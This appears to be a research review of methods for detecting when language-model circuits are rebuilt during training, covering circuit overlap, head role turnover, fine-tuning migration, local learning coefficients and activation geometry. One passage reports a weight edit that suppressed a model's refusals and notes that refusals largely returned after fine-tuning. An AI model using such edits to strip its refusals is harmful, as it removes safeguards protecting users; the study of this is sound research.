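There are two common ways to compare circuits at two checkpoints without knowing the algorithm. One is the overlap between their components, usually the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared components by the number found in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size that share half their components score one third. The other is the rank correlation between the components' scores, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and −1 if it is reversed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, add a third measure, circuit distance, which sums the changes in every edge's effect:

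distance = Σ | *I*(*e*, new) − *I*(*e*, old) |

Here *I*(*e*, ·) is the absolute effect of edge *e* at a checkpoint. They also rescale the sum so that tasks are comparable.

Suppose four edges have effects of 0.40, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.05 at the old checkpoint, and the circuit is the top two. The measures respond very differently to three possible changes:

| New effects | What happened | Overlap | Rank correlation | Distance (not rescaled) |
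|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.42, 0.40, 0.10 | Every effect doubled | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.21, 0.05 | Two nearly tied edges swapped places | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.05, 0.21, 0.20, 0.40 | The strongest and weakest edges swapped places | 0.33 | −0.8 | 0.70 |

Overlap doesn't show whether a swap is trivial or real, and distance is largest when the circuit has only grown stronger. Distance also leaves out the sign of an effect, so an edge that went from helping the answer to hurting it by the same amount would count as unchanged.

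Ties can make two circuits appear to overlap more or less than they do. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one with 75% of its weights held at zero, both trained to predict steps in logical proofs. The two models' top ten heads overlapped a lot when a fixed rule broke ties but much less when ties were broken at random. A fixed rule can pick the same heads in both models just because of how the heads are numbered. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The low overlap is not surprising, since the models were trained separately, but anyone comparing checkpoints faces the same choices about what to compare and how to break ties.

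Circuit extraction itself adds noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the method Tigges and colleagues used finds noticeably different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of prompts from the same source. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores vary from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure the effects exactly instead of estimating them. It suggests that circuits might have a stable core surrounded by components that fluctuate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives this idea some support. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the standard attention pattern for copying repeated text belonged to the core that the model's circuits shared.

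As with separately trained autoencoders, a comparison between checkpoints therefore needs a baseline from two extractions at the same checkpoint.

### Which lost heads still matter

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) combined a comparison of heads with ablation to study induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, these heads predict B after the next A. Xu screened every head for the induction attention pattern at 10 checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

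The set of induction heads at the time the circuit formed had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.29 to 0.33 with the final set. Some strong early heads lost the induction pattern, while other heads gained it late. Some of the heads that lost it became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token regardless of the text. Others now attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is a step in the same copying process. Ablation showed that the task still depended on this second group but no longer depended on the attention sinks.

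The low overlap thus reflects both real replacement and changes in label. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) supports this caution. It tested heads at 10 to 14 checkpoints of the same three models and found that the strength of a head's characteristic attention pattern doesn't track its causal function during training.

### Changing roles in OLMo-7B

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how OLMo-7B recalls facts such as a country's capital or a film's director. In each of 40 training snapshots, most about 21 billion tokens apart, they traced predictions back through the network to find the components that contributed to them. A "general" head contributes across whole sentences, while more specialized heads contribute only to answers for one type of fact or for one particular fact.

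The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. From one snapshot to the next, a general head kept its role 95% of the time, a head used for one type of fact 72% of the time, and a head used for a single fact 48% of the time. Accuracy reached 80% by 104 billion tokens of training for facts about places and by 293 billion for names of people, but the heads kept changing roles long afterwards.

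Much of this movement looks like heads repeatedly crossing a threshold. A head counts as having a role only if its activity score is above 0.1, so a head near that value can gain or lose a role through tiny changes. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, heads for single facts became inactive 402 times, and inactive heads took on that role 427 times. Repeated crossings would produce similar counts in both directions, but a steady replacement of heads could too. The study also reports an overlap of only 0.2 between the single-fact heads in the final model and those in the previous snapshot, but most of training took place between the two, from 838 billion to 2.7 trillion tokens.

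Feed-forward blocks changed roles much less and mostly stayed general. Hakimi and colleagues point out that this may be partly an artifact. They used a much higher threshold for these blocks, and each block contains thousands of neurons, so specialized neurons can come and go while the whole block still looks general.

### Locations that go out of date during fine-tuning

Some methods for updating a model first locate the components behind a skill and then train only those. Chen and colleagues tested whether the locations stay valid. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one task while trying to preserve performance on another, and extracted the circuit repeatedly along the way. Alongside distance, they measured circuit stability, which is the rank correlation between circuits extracted from two random samples of the task's data at the same checkpoint. Each cell gives the figure for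 attention and then for feed-forward components in Mistral-7B:

| Task | Circuit distance (× 10⁻⁵) | Circuit stability |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 / 0.74 | 0.59 / 0.76 |
| Facts (FEVER) | 1.15 / 0.46 | 0.88 / 0.95 |
| Facts (zsRE) | 1.20 / 0.41 | 0.86 / 0.94 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that skill circuits, which rely on attention, migrate during fine-tuning, while knowledge in feed-forward blocks mostly stays in place. They interpret low stability as a sign that the model hasn't yet mastered the task. It could also mean that the extraction is noisy, and noise would also raise the distance. But another of their experiments suggests that noise isn't the main cause of the distance. With 100,000 fine-tuning examples instead of 500, the stability of attention components on the Mary and John task rose from 0.55 to 0.70,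 but their distance fell only from 1.57 to 1.50.

A practical test on an arithmetic task is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues trained only the 800 components in the circuit they had found before fine-tuning, and this worked no better than training 800 random ones. They then ran ordinary fine-tuning, extracted the resulting circuit, and trained only its components, starting again from the original model. This clearly improved accuracy on both the arithmetic task and the one they wanted to preserve, so the old circuit was a poor guide to which components fine-tuning would rely on.

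In most of these experiments, the behavior changed along with the circuit. The closest case to an unchanged behavior is a task about choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Mistral-7B got more than 85% of these right before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning still replaced many of the circuit's important components. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning adds and removes connections mainly in the middle layers and barely changes the early ones. Laubrock also located the repair of negated statements in the middle layers.

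### An intact edit and a returning behavior

Circuit studies usually have to infer which parts of a model matter for a behavior, but Glass and colleagues knew exactly which weights they had edited to suppress refusals. Most refusals came back after ordinary fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals on average, while a form of reinforcement learning undid only 2%. The two also used different data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the training method or the data made the difference. Across 20 runs, including some with an edit that made answers shorter, the share of the behavior that returned did not correlate significantly with the share of the edit that training reversed.

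Someone who inspected only the edited weights would have concluded that the suppression still worked. A behavior can therefore change even if the weights that produced it stay intact, because the rest of the network can compensate. Glass and colleagues did not trace how the suppressed behavior returned, so it could have come through an existing pathway that grew stronger or through a new one. Their measurements also concern weights, and a small weight change can have a large effect on activations if it responds to a common input, so the old direction may have regained some of its role.

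### The order in which a circuit assembles

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) worked out how models learn an arbitrary labeling from examples in a prompt. The prompt might label complaints "bar" and compliments "foo", then give a new complaint for the model to label. In their account, some attention heads store the type of each sentence at the label that follows it. Later heads compare the new sentence with these stored types and copy the matching label. A separate signal suppresses this process until some label has appeared twice.

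They looked for three abilities in checkpoints of OLMo-2, using 30 prompts at each:

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | From the first checkpoint (21B tokens) | From the first checkpoint (42B tokens) |
| Usually giving no label when none has repeated | Between 315B and 839B tokens | From the first checkpoint |
| Choosing a label by the type of sentence | Never | By 630B tokens |

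Gao and Gao argue that this order follows from what each part requires. In the 7B model, however, the first two abilities were both present at the earliest checkpoint, so only the 1B model shows which of them came first.

At early checkpoints of the 7B model, removing the heads that detect repeated labels made the model give labels more often on prompts where no label had repeated. In the fully trained model, removing them had the opposite effect. Yet the model already withheld labels on most such prompts at 42 billion tokens. Similar heads seem to have taken on a different causal role, much as with the repeated name in Pythia, and here the behavior looked much the same.

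### Alike now, different under further training

Two checkpoints that match can also diverge later in training. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, studied this in one-layer transformers that learn addition modulo 97. Truong took a checkpoint, tripled the weight decay (which keeps weights small) for 200 steps, and compared its test loss 500 steps after the start with that of an undisturbed copy. The difference in loss was a reliable property of the checkpoint, since differences between checkpoints made up 93% of the relevant variance and random differences between repeated continuations made up the rest.

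Truong then computed 15 measurements of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a training run, they helped predict the response better than loss and weight size alone. When Truong used them to match checkpoints from separate runs, the gap between the matched checkpoints' responses was 16% smaller than with loss and weight size alone. But when Truong shuffled the additional information between runs, the matching did at least as well in 30% of trials.

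Two checkpoints can therefore match on information relevant to how they respond to further training and still respond differently. The test could have missed a weak effect, since it reliably detected only signals about eight times as strong as the one in the measurements. None of the 15 measurements described a circuit, so matching checkpoints by circuit might work better, but two models with the same circuit today may not keep it through the same fine-tuning.

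### Interchangeable parts or a new mechanism?

Here, a circuit counts as rebuilt if it has new components, even if its algorithm is the same. The studies of Pythia and OLMo leave little doubt that this happens while behavior stays steady. Their findings conflict on whether the algorithm changes too.

The path-patching results in Pythia support the idea that an algorithm can stay stable while the components that implement it change. Gao and Gao's comparisons between finished models support it too, since they found the same broad algorithm in Qwen, SmolLM and Llama, implemented by different heads. In Llama, no single head had much effect, but removing 24 heads that suppress the most recent label raised the model's preference for the right answer by 1.90 nats, compared with 0.12 for random heads. When a task is spread across this many heads, a ranking of single heads can change a great deal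 without any change in the algorithm. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, the base model's heads could still do the labeling task, which suggests that post-training had left that circuit largely in place.

Other evidence points to deeper change. Some of Xu's early induction heads did stop mattering, and Chen and colleagues found a pre-training circuit of little use for guiding fine-tuning. Both results could come from the same algorithm moving to new components. The reversed effects in Pythia and OLMo-2 are harder to explain that way, because a component that first worked against a result and later supports it has changed its role in the computation.

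The case for a stable algorithm is stronger for simple copying and lookup during pretraining, at least once the circuit has formed. It is still unclear whether algorithms stay stable during post-training, and none of these studies compares circuits for sycophancy or refusal across checkpoints.

Researchers could test whether the algorithm has changed by using an intervention for which two candidate algorithms would give different answers, since a list of components can't show this. In the name task, where John is the repeated name, the model might avoid it by its identity ("not John") or by its position ("not the second name"). Researchers could patch this signal from a prompt that begins "When John and Mary went to the store" into one that begins "When Mary and John", with John repeated in both. A model that relies on identity should still answer "Mary", while one that relies on position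 should avoid the first name and answer "John". A different result at two equally accurate checkpoints would be evidence of a new algorithm, even if every head had kept its role.

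## Can the shape of the loss landscape show where to look for a rebuild?

Probes, steering directions and circuits require researchers to choose a target in advance, while a crosscoder returns thousands of features to sort through. A team with 154 checkpoints can't test every behavior at each of them. If the team had one number per checkpoint that changed whenever training reorganized the network's computation, regardless of what that computation does, it could use that number to choose which checkpoints to examine first.

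One possible sign of a rebuild comes from the loss landscape, which is the model's prediction error (its loss) as a function of all its weights. Each checkpoint is a point in this landscape. Some small changes to its weights raise the loss, while others have no effect, perhaps because they cancel out or because the model doesn't use those weights. In singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, a solution counts as simpler the more ways its weights can change without affecting the loss.

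### Measuring freedom by volume

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom around a minimum *w*\* of the loss. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum's. As the tolerance *ε* shrinks, this volume behaves like

*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* · *ε*^*λ* · (log 1/*ε*)^(*m* − 1)

where *λ* is the LLC, *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that matters much less. The faster the volume shrinks, the higher the LLC and the less freedom the weights have.

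Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is *w*². The loss is within *ε* of the minimum when *w* lies between −√*ε* and √*ε*, an interval of width 2*ε*^(1/2), so the LLC, *λ*, is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴ instead, the width is 2*ε*^(1/4) and *λ* = 1/4. Making *ε* 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes 0 to the LLC. Contributions from independent weights add, so the loss *w*₁² + *w*₂⁴ + *w*₃⁴ has an LLC of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

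Steepness doesn't affect the LLC. A loss of 100*w*² gives a narrower interval than *w*², but the interval shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC is still 1/2. The LLC depends on how many directions the loss constrains and on the form of the constraint, whereas curvature measures how sharply the loss rises.

In the ideal case where training only rotates the activations and later layers compensate, the loss landscape around the new checkpoint has the same shape as before, so the LLC stays the same and the drift causes no false alarm. But swapping two attention heads within a layer also leaves the LLC unchanged, because their order is arbitrary. If one head takes over another's function exactly, the LLC will be the same before and after, and only the transition itself could show up in the LLC curve.

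### Estimating the LLC by disturbing the weights

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Lau and colleagues therefore introduced an estimator in 2023, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied throughout training:

*λ̂* = *nβ* · (average loss of sampled weights − loss of the checkpoint)

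The samples come from the neighborhood of the checkpoint *w*\*, with probability proportional to

exp(−*nβ* · *ℓ*(*w*) − (*γ*/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²)

Here *ℓ* is the loss, *n* is the number of examples, and *β* sets how strongly the sampling favors low loss. The localization strength *γ* keeps samples near the checkpoint. If many nearby parameter settings have low loss, the samples' loss is barely higher than the checkpoint's, and the estimate is low.

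The one-weight examples show why this works. With a loss of *w*² and no localization, the sampled *w* is normally distributed with variance 1/(2*nβ*). The average loss equals this variance, so multiplying it by *nβ* gives 1/2. With *w*⁴, the average loss is 1/(4*nβ*), so the same multiplication gives 1/4.

Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights slightly to lower the loss on a batch of data, pulls them back toward the checkpoint and adds random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 of these chains, each 200 steps long, at every checkpoint of a small language model, which took about 200 GPU hours in total.

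If *γ* is too small, a chain can move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, which lowers the estimate and can even make it negative. If *γ* is too large, the estimate depends on how steep the loss is, although the LLC is not supposed to. For a loss of *aw*², the estimate becomes *nβa* / (2*nβa* + *γ*). When *γ* is much larger than 2*nβa*, this is roughly *nβa*/*γ*, which is proportional to the steepness *a*.

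The definition also assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum. A checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't, because some directions still lead downhill. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when localization was strong enough, and they call the reason an open problem. A theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) may help explain why. If a model's gradients are nearly the same on the real data and on a simpler version of it, then under certain conditions the sampler follows nearly the same path on both. The estimate might therefore describe a minimum for the simpler patterns that the model has learned so far.

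### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile. They plotted LLC estimates against the logarithm of training time, smoothed the curve, and placed a stage boundary wherever its slope was zero or nearly zero.

The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. Given *n* training examples, a region of weights with loss *ℓ* and LLC *λ* has a score of roughly *nℓ* + *λ* log *n*, and the posterior favors the region with the lowest score. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but an LLC that is 10 higher. The simple solution has the lower score until *n* reaches about 9,100, after which the complex one does. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy for why learning might come in stages. The standard examples also explain only increases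 in the LLC.

The plateaus divided the language model's training into five stages, which the researchers then matched to changes in behavior and structure:

| Steps | Change found during the stage |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one (bigrams) |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens (*n*-grams) and begins to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
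| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads and gets better at using earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found as the model converges |

Previous-token heads and induction heads make up the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer records which token came before. When a token recurs, an induction head in the second layer uses these records to find what followed it last time.

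The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds, which is good evidence that the LLC curve reflects something systematic about training. The boundaries between stages aren't obvious from the loss curve. The last stage is less reliable, since it split into further stages in three of the five runs. The LLC also fell while the previous-token heads were forming, so a new component doesn't always raise it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may explain the drop.

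Their other model, with about 50,000 parameters, predicted a number from example pairs in its prompt. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, then learned to use them, and later got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. During that later period, the LLC fell and many weights in the final normalization layer went to zero. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes how similar models can also acquire a solution and later lose it.

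For this model, the researchers compared the LLC with statistics from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures curvature. The Hessian statistics showed only one of the four boundaries between stages. They depend mostly on the steepest directions, so they can miss changes in how many directions are free. However, two of the four boundaries were already clear in the loss curve, so the Hessian is a weak baseline here.

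### Narrowing the measure to one head

An LLC for the whole model can't show which part has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines the LLC in two ways. One is to vary only one head's weights while holding the rest fixed. The other is to measure the loss on a chosen dataset instead of the training data. The two can be combined.

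In the same kind of two-layer language model, the heads' curves started out similar and then diverged. Clustering the curves by shape recovered head types, such as previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorize common token combinations, that the researchers had assigned by other means. Two induction heads had nearly the same final value on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Ablation showed that this head mattered more for repeated patterns involving punctuation and special characters.

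The refined measure also helped the researchers find heads that changed roles. They suspected that some first-layer heads would stop memorizing simple token combinations once the two layers began working together, so they estimated each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler combinations. The values for a group of first-layer heads fell relative to their values on ordinary text, although the researchers still classified those heads as memorizing combinations based on ablations.

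The researchers then checked individual heads. At step 8,500, one first-layer head was responsible for one set of combinations. By the end of training, removing it mainly hurt bracket matching, which also relied on a second-layer head. Path patching confirmed that the interaction between the layers had changed at about the expected time. This is the clearest case in which researchers used landscape geometry to find a rebuilt part of a network. But they had a specific hypothesis and chose a dataset to test it, so the measure didn't find the change on its own.

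### Matches made after the fact

A stage boundary doesn't show which behavior changed. Hoogland and colleagues marked the boundaries first and then searched for changes that matched them, and a search across enough measurements is likely to find some change in almost any long stage. Barez and colleagues describe the evidence for the LLC as largely retrospective and note that nobody has shown that it can predict a transition in advance. Later work has the same limitation. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), for instance, shows that LLC curves track the onset of generalization in networks that master new examples long after fitting their training data, but it doesn't show that the curves can forecast that onset.

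For a stronger test, researchers could choose all settings on one PolyPythias run and mark the boundaries on another. They would look for rebuilt circuits only after marking the boundaries, checking both near them and at randomly chosen checkpoints. If rebuilding were equally common in both places, the boundaries would not help researchers choose where to look.

The boundaries also depend on choices researchers make. Hoogland and colleagues list the spacing between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether to use time or its logarithm, and the slope that counts as flat. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) shows how much such choices can matter. Urdshals and Urdshals trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads to sort ten numbers between 0 and 50. The models are small enough that the researchers could read from the weights which numbers each head copies.

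At first, the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers, and the LLC was fairly constant. They later divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell. Boundaries placed only at the LLC's minima and maxima would miss the overlap stage. Hoogland and colleagues' rule also allows boundaries where the LLC is nearly flat, so it might catch that stage, depending on the threshold.

Two other sorting models are more worrying because the LLC didn't signal the kind of change it was supposed to find, one that alters how the model works but has little effect on ordinary performance. In a three-head model, a head that had copied part of the number range began to counteract the other two instead. Neither the LLC nor the loss on ordinary lists reflected this, and only the loss on lists with closely spaced numbers fell. A two-head model trained on about 200 different numbers moved late in training to what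 looked like a qualitatively different solution, with no drop in the LLC.

Sampler settings add further uncertainty. The sorting study used between 2,000 and 200,000 recorded steps per chain, depending on the model, and looked for settings where small adjustments didn't change the result. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared two samplers on single attention heads at several step sizes. Standard SGLD could produce plausible but inaccurate curves without warning. A version that adapts the step size to each weight was steadier, and it failed obviously when the step was too large.

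### What happens at a billion parameters

Researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). No one had compared the estimates at this scale with a mechanism established by other means. Ji and colleagues made this comparison for Pythia-1B at all 154 checkpoints. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks as a circuit for closing nested brackets.

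They found that the standard sampler doesn't stay close to the checkpoint in a model of this size. In one set of tests, it moved the weights by a median of 4.8 times their typical size, and the final model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to an average of 10.6 nats. With the reference software's settings, no chain stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved, and at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Localization had to be about 7,000 times stronger to keep the samples in that region, and at that strength the loss had almost no influence on where they went. Other samplers may do better, but any estimate from a large model should be checked for how far the samples moved.

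Ji and colleagues therefore limited the weight changes and measured curvature directly. When a component's average curvature changed between neighboring checkpoints, the effect of ablating it tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for loss, weight size and training step. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they compared each component's curvature with the median ablation effect across the model, so most of the agreement came from a trend the components shared. Such a trend can't show which component is changing.

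A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, distinguished components better. Changes in the count had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the model-wide median. Within the bracket circuit, however, the correlation with a component's own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that an established component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the loss already constrains, which leaves the count unchanged, as when *w*² becomes 100*w*². The count also kept rising as they made the measurement more sensitive, so there was no single value to report.

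Over training as a whole, the standard SGLD estimates tracked how well a probe could read the distance to the last unclosed bracket, with a median correlation of 0.71, even though their samples had drifted. For changes between neighboring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.05. The estimates can therefore follow the general course of learning, but they're nearly useless for choosing which pair of checkpoints to compare.

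These measurements were also specific to brackets, so they did require choosing a behavior in advance. The result also depended on the kind of text. One LLC estimate ranked the final model's components much as ablation did on artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on ordinary text containing brackets.

Post-training adds another difficulty because the training objective changes from stage to stage. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapts the estimator to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. It notes that models trained with different settings can be compared directly if they are all evaluated with the same loss function. A curve running from SFT through reinforcement learning would also need a single loss function, because otherwise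 the effect of changing the objective could be mistaken for a new mechanism.

### A cheaper signal from the activations

Another global signal requires only a sample of text and the activations it produces. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), the researchers recorded the final layer's activation at the last token of many texts and measured how evenly its variance was spread across directions. If *pᵢ* is the share of variance along direction *i*, their main measure is

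RankMe = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

If 100 directions have equal shares of the variance, RankMe is 100. If one direction has half and the other 99 share the rest equally, RankMe is about 20. A second measure, *α*-ReQ, describes how quickly the variance falls from the largest direction to the smallest. Rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor changes neither measure, so simple coordinate drift doesn't cause false alarms here either.

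Across Pythia and OLMo-2 models, pretraining went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily:

- **Warmup:** the activations quickly collapsed onto a few directions, and the models produced repetitive text.
- **Entropy-seeking:** the activations spread out again, with RankMe growing two- to threefold. In Pythia, the models' probabilities came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely, and this match peaked near the end of the phase.
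- **Compression-seeking:** variance became concentrated in the main directions again. Accuracy on factual questions improved mostly in this phase.

Song and colleagues used a different measure of activations and found a similar fall, recovery and late fall across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, so the pattern doesn't depend on a single formula. Li and colleagues also tracked Tülu 3.1 through post-training, where SFT and DPO spread the activations out and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards concentrated them.

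These phases are too broad to show when a single head was replaced. The measures also respond most to the directions with the most variance, which a task may not depend on. When Li and colleagues removed the ten largest directions from Pythia-1B, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the same as guessing. Training could therefore rebuild the computation behind these answers in the smaller directions while hardly changing RankMe.

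## How can the methods be tested where the true mechanism is known?

Nobody knows when a mechanism changed inside a natural language model, so we can't count how often a method misses a change or reports a false one. False alarms matter a lot if changes are rare. Suppose the mechanism changed in 3 of the 153 gaps between a Pythia model's checkpoints, and a method catches 90% of changes but also flags 10% of the other gaps. It would flag about 18 gaps, and only about 3 of them would contain a change. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag about 4 gaps, and nearly 3 of them would be correct.

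To measure these rates, researchers need networks whose training history they control, so that they know when the mechanism changed. Behavior should be the same before and after the change, because otherwise a method could succeed just by detecting a difference in outputs. To test for false alarms, researchers also need one control in which the coordinates drift but the computation stays the same, and another in which the behavior changes but the mechanism doesn't.

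### A design with a known answer

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use a task that would suit such a test. The network reads ten numbers from 1 to 10 and determines whether each number appears exactly once. Different programs can do this correctly for every list. One sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, ..., 10. Another looks for duplicates, which is enough because a list of ten can only miss a number if it repeats another.

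Suppose a network implements the sorting program. To create drift alone, researchers could rotate the residual stream and adjust the layers that read from it, as in the earlier rotation example, if any normalization layers allow it. To create a rebuild, they could train the network further until it implements the counting program, with a penalty that keeps the directions for the input numbers in place. Making both changes would complete the two-by-two design.

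The probe in this example reads the third-smallest number, which the sorting program has to compute and the counting program doesn't. The expected results are:

| Method | Neither | Drift only | Rebuild only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Works | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Refitted probe | Works | Works | May fail | May fail |
| Frozen probe after a Procrustes map | Works | Works | May fail | May fail |
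| CKA | Near 1 | Near 1 | Lower | Lower |
| Features matched between separate SAEs | Turnover from the SAEs | Same turnover | More turnover | More turnover |
| Crosscoder | Stable decoders | Decoders turn | Births and deaths | Births, deaths and turning |
| Circuit overlap | High | High | Low | Low |
| Patching in another list's third-smallest number | Changes the answer as sorting predicts | Same effect, along the rotated direction | No such effect | No such effect |
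| LLC | Same | Same | May differ | May differ |

The patching test gives the clearest prediction. A valid list has a 3 in third place after sorting, so patching in a 2 should turn "yes" into "no" if the network still compares the sorted list with 1, 2, ..., 10. A refitted probe is less decisive because the third-smallest number might still be readable in a network that only counts.

For the control with changed behavior, researchers could add a constant to the logit for "no". The network would then reject some valid lists, although it still sorts them correctly. Any method that indicates a rebuilt mechanism here is only tracking the output. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) provides a more natural version. It took networks compiled from a program and fine-tuned them on data containing a misleading shortcut. The networks learned the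 shortcut as a "wrapper" confined to a few weights, and pruning those weights removed it. This control is slightly impure because the wrapper is itself a small new mechanism.

The design also needs a case where the same algorithm moves to different attention heads. Circuit overlap should then fall, while patching should still have its effect. Without this case, a method that only detects new components would appear to detect new algorithms.

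### Networks that change their solution during training

Modular addition is the best-understood example. The network adds two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so 100 + 20 modulo 113 is 7. Small networks usually memorize their training pairs first and begin to answer unseen pairs correctly much later, a delay known as grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the later solution in 2023. The network converts each number *a* into an angle *ωa* for a handful of frequencies *ω* that fit the wrap-around, and combines the angles with the identity

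cos *ω*(*a* + *b*) = cos *ωa* cos *ωb* − sin *ωa* sin *ωb*

It then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos *ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is highest for the right *c*. With several frequencies, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, so they could measure progress continuously. One measure is the loss when only those frequencies are kept in the output. Another is how much worse the answers on training pairs get when those frequencies are removed. Both measures begin to change before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps.

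This is a case where the mechanism really is replaced while behavior stays the same, as long as researchers test only on training pairs, which the network answers correctly both before and after the change. But the new solution grows while the old one fades, so the mechanism doesn't change at a single step. A method would have to reproduce the curve of this change over training, which is harder to score than a yes-or-no answer.

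A transformer trained on in-context regression can change from one solution to another, and both have known formulas. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, a transformer receives up to 16 examples, each with an eight-number input *x* and an output *y* = *t·x* plus noise. The hidden vector *t*, called the task, is the same throughout a sequence, and the network has to predict each *y* from the examples before it. During training, *t* always comes from a fixed set of *M* tasks.

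A general solution, ridge regression, estimates the task from the examples alone:

*t̂* = (*XᵀX* + *σ*²*I*)⁻¹*XᵀY*

where *X* and *Y* hold the earlier inputs and outputs, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. The specialized solution instead averages the *M* training tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples:

weight of task *m* ∝ exp(−Σ (*y* − *tₘ·x*)² / 2*σ*²)

Suppose *t* is a single number, the training tasks are 1 and 3, and *σ*² = 0.125, as in the study. After one example with *x* = 1 and *y* = 2.5, ridge regression estimates 2.5 / 1.125 ≈ 2.2. The specialized solution puts nearly all its weight on task 3, which fits the example better, and estimates 3.0. Researchers can therefore compute how far each checkpoint's predictions are from those of both formulas.

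The study trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters at many values of *M*. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the specialized solution, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended between the two. The most useful networks for testing are those trained on 16 to 128 tasks, which first approached ridge regression and then moved toward the specialized solution. Their error on new tasks fell, then rose as they adapted to the training tasks.

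The researchers also found this change without using the formulas. They recorded the predictions of all the networks at all the checkpoints and looked for the directions in which the predictions varied most. The second direction lined up with the difference between the two solutions. But the first two directions together explained only 27.5% of the variation, so they left out much of the networks' development.

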